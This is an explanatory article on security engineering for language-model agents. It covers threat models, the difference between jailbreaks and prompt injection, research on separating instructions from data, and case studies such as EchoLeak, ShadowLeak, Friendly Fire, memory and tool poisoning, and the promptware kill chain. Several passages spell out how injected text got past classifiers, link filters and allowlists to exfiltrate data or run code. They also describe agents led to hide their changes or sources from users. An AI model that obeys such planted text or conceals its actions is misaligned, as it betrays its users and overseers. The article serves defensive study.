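# The security mindset applied to language-model systems: fuzzing, adversarial inputs and designs against prompt injection

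## What does the security mindset ask of someone building on a language model?

The security mindset is the habit of asking what someone could make a system do, rather than whether it does what its makers intended. Engineers have long applied it to locks, payment cards and operating systems. Since about 2022 they have also applied it to software built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such software reads text that strangers can write, and increasingly acts on it.

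The usual illustration is a toy. Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset*, an essay of March 2008, remembered opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer filled in an address so that the company could post some. The friend marvelled that ants could come by mail. What interested Schneier was that the company would send live ants to anybody he cared to name. The essay also describes a student who got her car back from a dealership's workshop by giving her last name. Most customers would find that convenient; a few would wonder whose car they could drive away in. Good engineers think about how to make things work, Schneier argues, and this other way of thinking does not come naturally to them. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on risks from AI, later called the mere imagining of attacks "ordinary paranoia" and asked for something more demanding.)

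Misdirected ants do little harm, which is why they interested the computer scientist Ed Felten. His reply, Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, is about cases where an adversary can cause an odd result that does no direct damage. Felten would remove them anyway, because a clever adversary can combine several into something dangerous. He gives the example of companies that put donotreply.com addresses on their outgoing mail, although they did not own the domain, presumably thinking that any replies would vanish. Then someone registered it and began receiving bounced messages, some of them with bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have worked out in advance what might arrive at those addresses, or they could have stopped using them simply because no good would come of it. Felten prefers the second course because it also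 protects people who would have got the analysis wrong.

### Faults by chance and faults by choice

Several readers objected under Felten's post that all this was just good engineering. One argued that, over a few billion events, chance produces trickier failures than any human enemy could. That argument has some merit, but another reader's example shows where it fails. Some file formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. A programmer can safely ignore the possibility that the same string appears inside the attachment by accident. But suppose the program builds its "random" string from the clock and a counter. An accidental match is still very unlikely, but someone who knows both values can predict the string and write a file that contains it. By the reader's estimate, this raises the odds of a match from 1 in 2^192 to 1 in 100 or better.

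Anderson and Needham named this contrast in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Murphy's computer goes wrong at random, while Satan's computer is controlled by an opponent and gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, in which machines identify one another by exchanging two to five messages. Even in protocols this short, errors went unnoticed for twelve years in one case and seventeen in another, the second in a protocol Needham had helped design. The paper also describes a British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. Honest withdrawals all worked, but a thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the money. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) extends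 the distinction to software in general, where reliability means surviving random faults and security means surviving an intelligent enemy who keeps trying.

Suppose a program fails on one input in a million. Someone who gives it 50 ordinary inputs a day has about a 1.8% chance of hitting the fault in a given year, and would wait 55 years for it on average. An attacker who automatically tries ten random inputs a second would get through a million in 28 hours, with a 63% chance of hitting the fault. An attacker with some idea of what triggers it needs far fewer tries. Once attackers find an input that works, they can use it again on every other copy of the program.

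Let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on input x and 0 otherwise. Reliability depends on the average of f over the inputs people happen to send, here 0.000001, whereas security depends on the maximum of f over the inputs an attacker can find and deliver, which is 1. If the program's output is partly random, f(x) is the probability of failure, and the attacker looks for an input that makes it large. A test suite drawn from normal use estimates the average but gives very little information about the maximum.

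### The parts of a language-model system

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. All the text the model receives at one step is its context. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions about what the product is for and how it should behave. The user's request and the earlier turns of the conversation follow.

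A model on its own only produces text. To let it do things, developers define a format for tool calls. A tool call is a stretch of output that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a web search and its search terms. Ordinary code around the model detects the call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, and this agent loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call. An agent is a language model run in such a loop with tools. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, separate tools that only fetch information from tools that change something, such as writing a file or sending an email.

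An assistant might have tools to read its user's mail, search the web and send messages. The user asks it to find out when the plumber is coming and to let the neighbour know. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to search the mailbox, and the code adds three emails to the context. On the second pass, it outputs a web search for the plumbing firm, because the emails mention only a time "after the first job". On the third pass, it outputs a message to the neighbour.

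An assistant that reads a user's email, searches the web and sends messages makes a good demonstration. Someone with the security mindset sees that anybody who knows the user's address can put text into the model's context, as can the owner of any web page that turns up in a search. They also see that the assistant can write to anyone in the user's name. Suppose a tester finds that a stranger's email can make the assistant end its summaries with a rhyme. A developer under deadline might well leave this alone because it is a harmless failure in Felten's sense, but it shows that a stranger's words can change the model's output, and some of that output is tool calls.

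### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often mix up the names of two attacks on these systems. The clearest way to tell them apart is to ask who is attacking and who is harmed.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. For example, the owner of the mail assistant might coax it into drafting a blackmail letter, which its developer has forbidden. The attacker is the user, and the harm falls on the developer, or on outsiders if the output helps somebody hurt them. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that makes a model-based system depart from what its user or developer intended. In the form that matters most for agents, the attacker is a stranger and the victim is the user. A stranger might send the owner an email whose text leads the assistant to forward her bank letters to him. This is called indirect prompt injection because he places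 the text in content the assistant reads while working, instead of talking to the assistant himself.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes much the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, and indirect injection as one that works through outside resources such as documents and web pages. It also includes direct prompt injection, where users override the developer's system prompt with their own instructions, and here jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack that exists only where an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. He took the name from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The analogy is close because a model also receives its instructions and the text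 it has to read through one channel.

The distinction determines which defences are useful. Suppose the developer allows the assistant to write only to people in the owner's address book. This stops the thief who wants the bank letters, unless he is in the address book, but not the blackmailer, who can copy the letter out and post it herself. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content problem of a chatbot that produces something harmful from the authorization problem of an agent that does something harmful. Security engineers have worked on authorization for half a century.

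### Six older principles

Much of that work goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They had seen people break into one general-purpose system after another, including systems whose designers had cared about security, and they knew of no method for building a large system without flaws. They thought this was difficult partly because security is a negative requirement, in that the system must prevent every unauthorised act. So they offered eight rules of thumb, four of which come up constantly in work on agents, together with an older rule from cryptography and one that became prominent later.

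The oldest principle is Kerckhoffs's. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), he required that a cipher system should need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the code books and devices, which too many people carry into battle. The requirement didn't cover the key, which correspondents can change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalizes that any secret is a point where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. For the mail assistant, this means assuming that the attacker has read the system prompt and knows which filter scans incoming mail. The mailbox password may stay secret, because the owner can change it quickly. Saltzer and Schroeder report, however, that people accustomed to military security would also keep the design secret, to make attacks harder.

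*Least privilege* means that every program and user has only the permissions the job needs. An assistant summarising the morning's email doesn't need to send anything, so the developer can turn off sending for that task.

*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, even when it resembles one approved earlier. The mail assistant's code should check the tenth outgoing message of a session just as it checked the first. Such checks can easily be incomplete. Kim and colleagues describe how AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, compared only the first word of an operating-system command with its list of permitted commands, so a second command chained onto the same line went unchecked.

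Under *fail-safe defaults*, the system refuses anything that hasn't been expressly allowed. The developer of the mail assistant would list the addresses it may write to rather than the forbidden ones, because the owner will notice an omission sooner. If she forgets to include her sister, the message fails and she corrects the list the same day. With a list of forbidden addresses that omits a thief's, she would see nothing wrong until the assistant had already sent him her emails.

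*Economy of mechanism* is the principle that protective code should be simple and small. Ordinary use will not expose a mistake in the checks, because ordinary users do not look for improper ways in, so somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line. Code that compares a recipient with a list is short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, but nobody can review a second language model that judges whether a message seems suspicious in this way.

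*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls *defence in depth* the most prominent principle to emerge since the 1975 list. It means using several different safeguards, so that when one fails another still works. The mail assistant might have a filter on incoming mail, a list of permitted recipients, and a step that asks the owner before anything with an attachment goes out. The safeguards need to be designed together because, as Kim and colleagues warn, a step that cleans up text can remove safety instructions that a later safeguard relies on.

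How much the layers add is disputed. Three filters that each stop 99 attacks in 100 would let only one in a million through if their misses were independent, but an attacker will look for a message that all three miss, and can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, under indirect injection by an attacker who adapted to its responses. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of test cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded in about 99% of cases, so some cases were probably much harder to crack than others.

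Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, distrusts talk of defence in depth for this reason. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. His objection is strongest when every layer works by judging whether text looks dangerous, since better wording may get past them all. It is weaker against the list of permitted recipients, provided only the owner can edit it, because the code will still block the message if an email gets the model to write to a stranger.

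## Why can text that a model reads take control of it?

A stranger's email can get the mail assistant to write to him because the model receives his words and the owner's request in one sequence of tokens. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one email is from the thief who wants her bank letters. Between two paragraphs about an invoice, he has put a sentence telling the assistant to forward those letters to him.

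### One email, step by step

Once the assistant has fetched the mail, its context holds the system prompt, the owner's request, the tool call and the text of the emails. The surrounding code separates these parts with markers, which are tokens that show where a user's turn or a tool result begins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that ordinary programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent keeps all its inputs in one context, divided only by the markers.

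The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The word "forward" gets the same vector whether the owner typed it or the thief did. Dozens of layers of arithmetic follow. In each layer, the model updates the vector at every position with a weighted sum of contributions from that position and the earlier ones. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum by where the text came from:

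update = (sum of aⱼvⱼ over trusted positions j) + (sum of aⱼvⱼ over untrusted positions j)

Here vⱼ is the contribution of position j and aⱼ is its weight. The model computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so the wording of the email affects how much the email counts. The arithmetic does not force the second sum to be zero, and nobody would want it to, because the assistant could not summarise an email that had no effect on its output.

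At the last position, the model computes probabilities for the next token. That token could begin a summary or a tool call that forwards the bank letters. Developers train models to make the forwarding call very unlikely after a tool-result marker. But the model learned this tendency from examples, and other features of the context can outweigh it. If the software picks the tokens of the forwarding call, the surrounding code runs it like any other call.

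The same thing can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated email client running on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. The system prompt told the model never to act on requests found in emails. When it had to summarise a message about a team-building event, in which a colleague asked the recipient to confirm by email, it called the function for sending mail.

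Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that, inside four open models, the style of a text outweighed the markers around it. They put identical passages of web text between different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal vectors, which kind of marker surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then placed user messages from 200 real conversations between markers for tool results. The classifier still put the probability that this was user text at 76–88%, and the probability that it was tool output at no more than 20%.

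The classifier's ratings also predicted what an agent would do. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command the same and varying only the words around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the classifier rated the command least user-like, and in 70% in the group where it rated the command most user-like. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

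### From a translation trick to a stranger's web page

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text into French, would print a taunt instead if the text told it to. Warning the model that the text might contain tricks did not help. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that programmers were building products the same way, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed. Within days, people on Twitter got a recruitment company's bot to threaten the US president.

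Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured the effect that November in *Ignore Previous Prompt* by adding short handwritten attacks to 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. With the best settings, the attacks made the most vulnerable GPT-3 model print a phrase of the attacker's choosing in 58.6% of attempts. On the same model, the best attack for extracting the application's own prompt succeeded in 23.6% of attempts. The weakest model printed the attacker's phrase in only 13.8% of attempts. Presumably the stronger model was easier to hijack because it was better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

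In all these cases the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead leave text where a model would fetch it. The researchers built a mock mail assistant on GPT-4 that could read messages, look up the address book and send mail. An email containing an injection made it send the injection on to other people, whose assistants could then spread it further. The researchers also hid an instruction in a web page where visitors would not see it but Microsoft's Bing Chat could read it through the browser's sidebar. The instruction was to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat first made small talk about the user's plans and job, which the researchers had not scripted. The paper presents these attacks as demonstrations and gives no success rate.

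Plain injections now fail more often. Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Most of the models they tested uploaded a private file in 0–2% of attempts, though one small open model did so in 26%. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% for every model.

### What SQL has and English lacks

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless programmer might search a table of emails by joining the sender's name to the rest of the query:

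```
"SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE sender = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses the remaining letters as SQL. An attacker can trigger the same fault deliberately by typing an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, such as a command that deletes the table, which the database then runs.

The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program passes the name separately:

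```
"SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE sender = ?", [name]
```

The database parses the query before it receives the name. The parsed query has one comparison, with one empty place for a value. Whatever the attacker types goes into that place, and the database treats all of it as the sender's name to search for.

Two other old attacks exploit the same confusion. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more input into a block of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites values that control what the program does next. In cross-site scripting, a website inserts a visitor's text into a page without encoding it, and other visitors' browsers run it as code.

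Willison at first hoped for a parameterised prompt, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Two slots in the interface achieve little if the model can still follow instructions from either. In April 2023 Willison added that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the models of the time.

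The database can keep commands and values separate because SQL's grammar determines which of the two each character belongs to. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a programmer who points out that the older attacks exploit correctable mistakes in syntax, but a prompt has no formal syntax to get wrong. "Please send the March statement to my accountant" is an instruction when the owner types it. In an email from her sister, it is something to mention in the summary, unless the owner has said "deal with whatever my sister needs", which makes it an instruction again. The words are the same each time, so no parser could tell from their form whether they are an instruction.

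*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Security staff who think of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection may therefore wait for a complete fix that never comes. David C also worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of break-ins to bring better defaults.

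This objection applies to the remedy the comparison suggests and leaves its account of the cause mostly intact. Narisetty and colleagues still draw a useful lesson from SQL, where programmers beat the attack by changing the structure so that they no longer had to recognise malicious queries. If such a structure can't be built into the model, engineers can try to build one around it.

### The confused deputy

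David C would rather describe the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its legitimate authority on his behalf. The thief has no password for the owner's mailbox, and the mail server would refuse if he asked it for her bank letters. But the assistant has access. When it forwards the letters to him, the server receives a valid request from the owner's account and complies, so the theft succeeds even though every permission check works as designed.

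Programmers can often fix an ordinary confused deputy by having it check the rights of whoever made the request, but it has to know who that was. The mail assistant's tool call includes a function, a recipient and some attachments, but doesn't record whether the owner's words or the thief's led the model to make it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting to eliminate them. The worst case to plan for is that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation could not tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

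### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed the first quantitative measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, instructions s and data d. They then take a short unrelated task x, called a probe, and place it in one input or the other. The separation score is the average, over many such triples, of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

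where D measures how different the two distributions of outputs are. A model that simply glued its inputs together, with the probe at the join, would score zero, because moving the probe across the join would change nothing.

Nobody can compute this exactly, since a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore gave each probe a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the model has to classify the mood of a paragraph about a failed product launch. The probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". Suppose a model prints the witness in 80 of 100 cases when the probe is among the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 it also prints the witness when the probe is in the data instead. The model has separated instructions from data in the other 20 of the 80 cases,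 so its score is 25%. The researchers call the 80% utility, although it covers only these simple probes.

Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items. They used the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data, and tested nine models available in early 2024. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model struggles to do two tasks at once and drops the second. The averages for the seven open models show what the usual remedies achieved:

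| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best handwritten prompt telling the model what is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Added tokens found by optimisation | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-4 did much better with a good prompt, reaching 95.3% separation and 96.6% utility, but it still carried out probes in the data hundreds of times. It may also have had an advantage, since it wrote much of the dataset.

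The scores are imperfect, partly because user messages stand in for data and developers train models to obey users. Searching for the witness can also make models seem worse than they are because, as *SecOPD* (2026) notes, the word may occur inside another word, or a model may quote the probe without following it. Refusals can make a model seem better in a simpler count, since a model that refused everything would never print a witness. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore screens refusals out. Even then, versions of Llama 3.1 trained to respect the source of an instruction carried out 11.8–13.9% of the probes in the data. The probes are harmless questions fixed in advance, so a high score is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who searches for better wording.

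Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, later gave the model the label it lacks by rotating every data token's vector in the first step of the computation. They took the vector's numbers in pairs and turned each pair by 90 degrees. "Forward" in an email therefore has a different vector from "forward" in a request, and nothing the thief writes can undo the rotation, because the surrounding software decides which text is data. After ordinary training without examples of attacks, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models with markers and a written explanation. When the researchers gave the probes unrotated vectors, the model carried them out almost twice as often, so the rotation itself made a difference.

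The modification did not make the models safe. On one set of static indirect injections, the average share of test cases in which the attack succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another it fell only from 45% to 36%. A classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly in the first layer of the modified model examined, so the information was there, but such models still sometimes followed the wrong text. The tests covered only single exchanges, on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

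None of this proves that separation is impossible, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues write that no experiment could. Pant and colleagues try to prove something close to that. They require a model's decisions about tool calls and refusals to stay the same when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning, for example in another encoding. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best possible guess about which one an internal vector came from is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is 1 if the two kinds of vector never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. At a TV of 0.98, the error is 1%. Untrusted text also affects the decision through the weighted sum, and no finite amount of training can check every way of encoding a message. So nothing inside the model can guarantee that it meets the requirement.

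The argument does not fully support the paper's claim that perfect prevention is impossible. The overlap in the first layer follows from trusted and untrusted texts sharing words, but Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the deeper layers, where the decisions form. Their requirement also fits prompt injection poorly, because it lets decisions depend on what untrusted text means. A mail assistant that obeyed every emailed request, regardless of wording, would satisfy the requirement. The argument does support the narrower claim that good behaviour on tested inputs does not guarantee good behaviour on others. It does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems where code outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

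## Who attacks these systems, and by what routes?

David C's worst case is an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call, but it doesn't specify who could gain that access or what resources they would need. Security engineers answer such questions in a threat model, which states what needs protecting, from whom, what the attacker can see and control, and what resources the attacker has. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files. The attacker wants internal information and can email the employee, but he can't query Copilot, so he depends on her using it occasionally. The threat model also assumes that the company's spam filter lets his email through.

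A threat model for the mail assistant can follow the same pattern. Its trust boundaries are the points where text or other data passes between parties who trust each other to different degrees.

| Part of the model | For the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | The owner's mail, including her bank letters; the power to write to people in her name |
| Trust boundaries | Where emails and web pages enter the context; where messages and web requests leave |
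| Entry points | Any email to her address; any web page that a search turns up |
| Attacker's knowledge | The system prompt, the tools and the mail filter, but not her password |
| Attacker's access | He can send mail and publish pages, but cannot type into her assistant or read its answers |
| Attacker's budget | A subscription to the same product, and a few weeks |
| Attacker's goal | A copy of the bank letters |

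Developers can easily underestimate how many attempts an attacker can make. The thief can take out his own subscription to the assistant, fill a mailbox with invented bank letters and practise on it until an attack email works, so the first one the owner receives may be the thief's hundredth attempt.

The attacker's access also matters. He cannot read the assistant's answers, so he needs the tool for sending messages to get the letters out. A swindler who only wants the owner to call a fake plumber doesn't need that tool, because a wrong phone number in a summary is enough. The developer would need a second threat model for the swindler and a third for an owner who jailbreaks her own assistant.

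### What the attacker controls at each entry point

The owner of a web page controls everything on it, including parts that visitors never see, such as comments in the page's code or letters one pixel high. He can't make an agent visit, but he can write the page so that it ranks well for a search the agent is likely to run. An attacker may not need his own page. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on criminal forums, describes plans to hide injections in adverts that would load on other people's sites.

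An attacker doesn't always have to write an injection. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, a guide to the site for AI readers. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers collected 8,265 such files and found that 120 of them pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. As with donotreply.com, a stranger could register one of these names and control what was there. The researchers registered a handful and put up packages that would contact their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more machines did so later. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had installed the packages.

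The sender of an email controls the whole message. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested an unguarded email summariser in a laboratory and used ordinary formatting tricks to hide the injection from human readers. Calendar invitations can be even more convenient for an attacker, because some calendars add them before the recipient has accepted. The sender can't choose when the assistant will read the message or what else will be in the context.

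An agent may also run injected text as code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test by Salt Labs on Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail. Manus recognised plainly worded injections and warned its user. The researchers then emailed harmless JavaScript written in an obscure notation that uses very few different characters. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it and warned the user only afterwards. Its developer has since fixed the flaw.

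Attackers can also use shared documents and web forms. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which sharing a Google document was enough to make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak company data. In another case, a stranger typed an injection into a web form for sales enquiries, and an agent from the software company Salesforce later read it. The agent could send data only to approved domains, but one of these had expired, and the attacker could buy it for $5.

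A coding agent reads source code, documentation and bug reports. Anyone who can contribute to the project, or who wrote a library it uses, controls some of that text. Many agents also look for a file called AGENTS.md and follow it as the developer's instructions. NVIDIA describes a malicious library that writes its own AGENTS.md when it detects that it is running inside Codex. The file contains instructions to insert a five-minute delay into Go programs and to leave the change out of Codex's summaries.

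An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's provider writes and the surrounding code places in the context. Tool poisoning means hiding an injection in that description. Many providers offer tools through MCP servers, programs that follow a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security firm Ox Security surveyed 542,207 software components from July to October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, and in 26% of the flagged skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. These percentages don't show how common poisoned tools are overall, because they cover only flagged components. Buyers would have trouble checking the servers themselves, since 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own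 infrastructure, where nobody else could verify the code.

The last two entry points, stored memory and other agents, are indirect because the attacker first has to get his text in by one of the other routes. If the assistant then saves the text as a memory, it can return in conversations unrelated to the original email. If the assistant passes a summary to the accountant's agent, the attacker controls whatever he managed to get into the summary. Brodt and colleagues describe the Morris II worm of March 2024, a fuller version of Greshake and colleagues' self-spreading email that also made email assistants leak data.

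### Three attacks by researchers

EchoLeak took data out of Copilot with a single email and without a click from the victim. Aim Security's research team reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The account by the team's head, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, shows how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that repeats the same instructions under headings such as onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot retrieves passages by topic, so the repetition makes it likelier that one of them will match what she asks about.
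2. A classifier checks incoming text for injections. It misses this one because the instructions read like a request to the employee and never mention an AI.
3. The employee asks Copilot a question. It retrieves part of the email together with internal material, and the model follows the instruction to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot's code removes outside links from answers, but it recognises only the usual way of writing them. The attacker has specified a less common one.
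5. A link would still need a click. The attacker therefore asks for an image, which the browser fetches automatically.
6. The browser loads images only from approved domains. One of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so the attacker routes the request through it and reads the secret in his server's log.

The email also asked, supposedly for compliance reasons, that nobody refer to it, and so Copilot left it out of its sources.

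Clever wording defeated the classifier in step 2, which was a model-level defence. The link filter and the list of approved domains were ordinary code with ordinary security flaws. The filter did not cover every way of writing a link, which is a lapse in complete mediation, and the list included a service that would forward a request to anyone.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, though it was real-world only in that it worked on a product in use. Willison saw it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products.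 Such leaks occur when a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta".

A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring might have shown no trace. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

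A 2026 attack on coding agents needed fewer steps. On 8 July, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, which targets agents that look for security flaws in other people's code. *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that they altered a copy of geopy, a popular Python library, and placed injections in its documentation and source files. According to The Hacker News (2026), when a developer asks the agent to test the project's security, the agent reads a recommendation in the README to run a security script before submitting changes. It runs the script, which starts the attacker's program on the developer's machine with no warning or request for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5, in settings that let the agent proceed without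 asking.

Earlier attacks on such agents mostly used configuration files, a route Anthropic had patched three times in six months, according to The Hacker News. Those files make Claude Code ask whether the user trusts the folder, but a README does not. The README's instruction to run a security script also suited a security review, so the agent had no obvious departure from its task to notice. The EchoLeak email had been disguised in much the same way, as office correspondence.

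ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the security company Forcepoint demonstrated memory poisoning on a travel assistant in 2026. The attacker publishes a page that looks like an advisory on emergency bookings and ranks well in searches. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page. A separate program then extracts all the text, visible and hidden, and passes it to the model without the formatting that would show which parts were hidden from human visitors. The assistant saves the hidden text to long-term memory as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, it retrieves the memory and recommends a fake provider.

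By that time the user may have forgotten the first search, and the attacker may have taken the page down. Unless the memory records its source, nothing connects the bad advice with a stranger's website. Forcepoint suggests scoring each memory for risk before the assistant stores it, and rejecting the riskiest or asking the user about them. This should catch a memory that tells the assistant to ignore its rules. It seems less likely to catch a false but ordinary-looking fact, such as the name of a travel agency.

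### From one injection to a chain

Brodt and colleagues, who include Bruce Schneier, argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for attacks like these. They prefer "promptware", meaning malware that consists of prompts and runs on an application's language model. They also adapt the kill chain, security analysts' term for the sequence of stages in an intrusion.

Their chain has seven stages. The first is initial access, when the attacker's text enters the context. The second is privilege escalation, when the attacker uses a jailbreak, if one is needed, to get the model past its training or system prompt. In reconnaissance, the injected text makes the model identify the files and tools it can reach. Persistence keeps the text available for later sessions. In command and control, the model repeatedly fetches new orders from the attacker. Lateral movement spreads the attack to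 other agents, applications or people. The last stage is the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. Attackers can skip or combine stages.

An injected instruction stored in an email takes effect only when a query retrieves the email, whereas one stored in ChatGPT's memory feature enters every later conversation. In October 2024 a researcher used the memory feature to build the first example of command and control through prompt injection. A web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly return to a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the attacker could post new commands. Until then, an attacker could not change an injection after sending it.

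The paper sorts 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the number of stages they reached. None of the three from 2023 reached at least four stages, but seven of the twelve from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack reached more than five.

These figures support the claim that attacks have grown longer, but less strongly than they first appear to. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the collection has only three cases from 2023. The share with at least four stages then rose from 58% to 71%, but the researchers chose the cases for prominence. The scoring also counts text waiting in a mailbox as persistence, so EchoLeak reaches four stages with one email. Some of the growth therefore reflects changes in the products, since an assistant with a mailbox, a memory and a terminal offers more stages to reach. Many of the cases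 are also demonstrations. The paper's first case of real financial loss, $47,000 from an AI agent called Freysa in November 2024, came from a public game in which players paid for the chance to persuade the agent to hand over its money.

### What people have tried outside the laboratory

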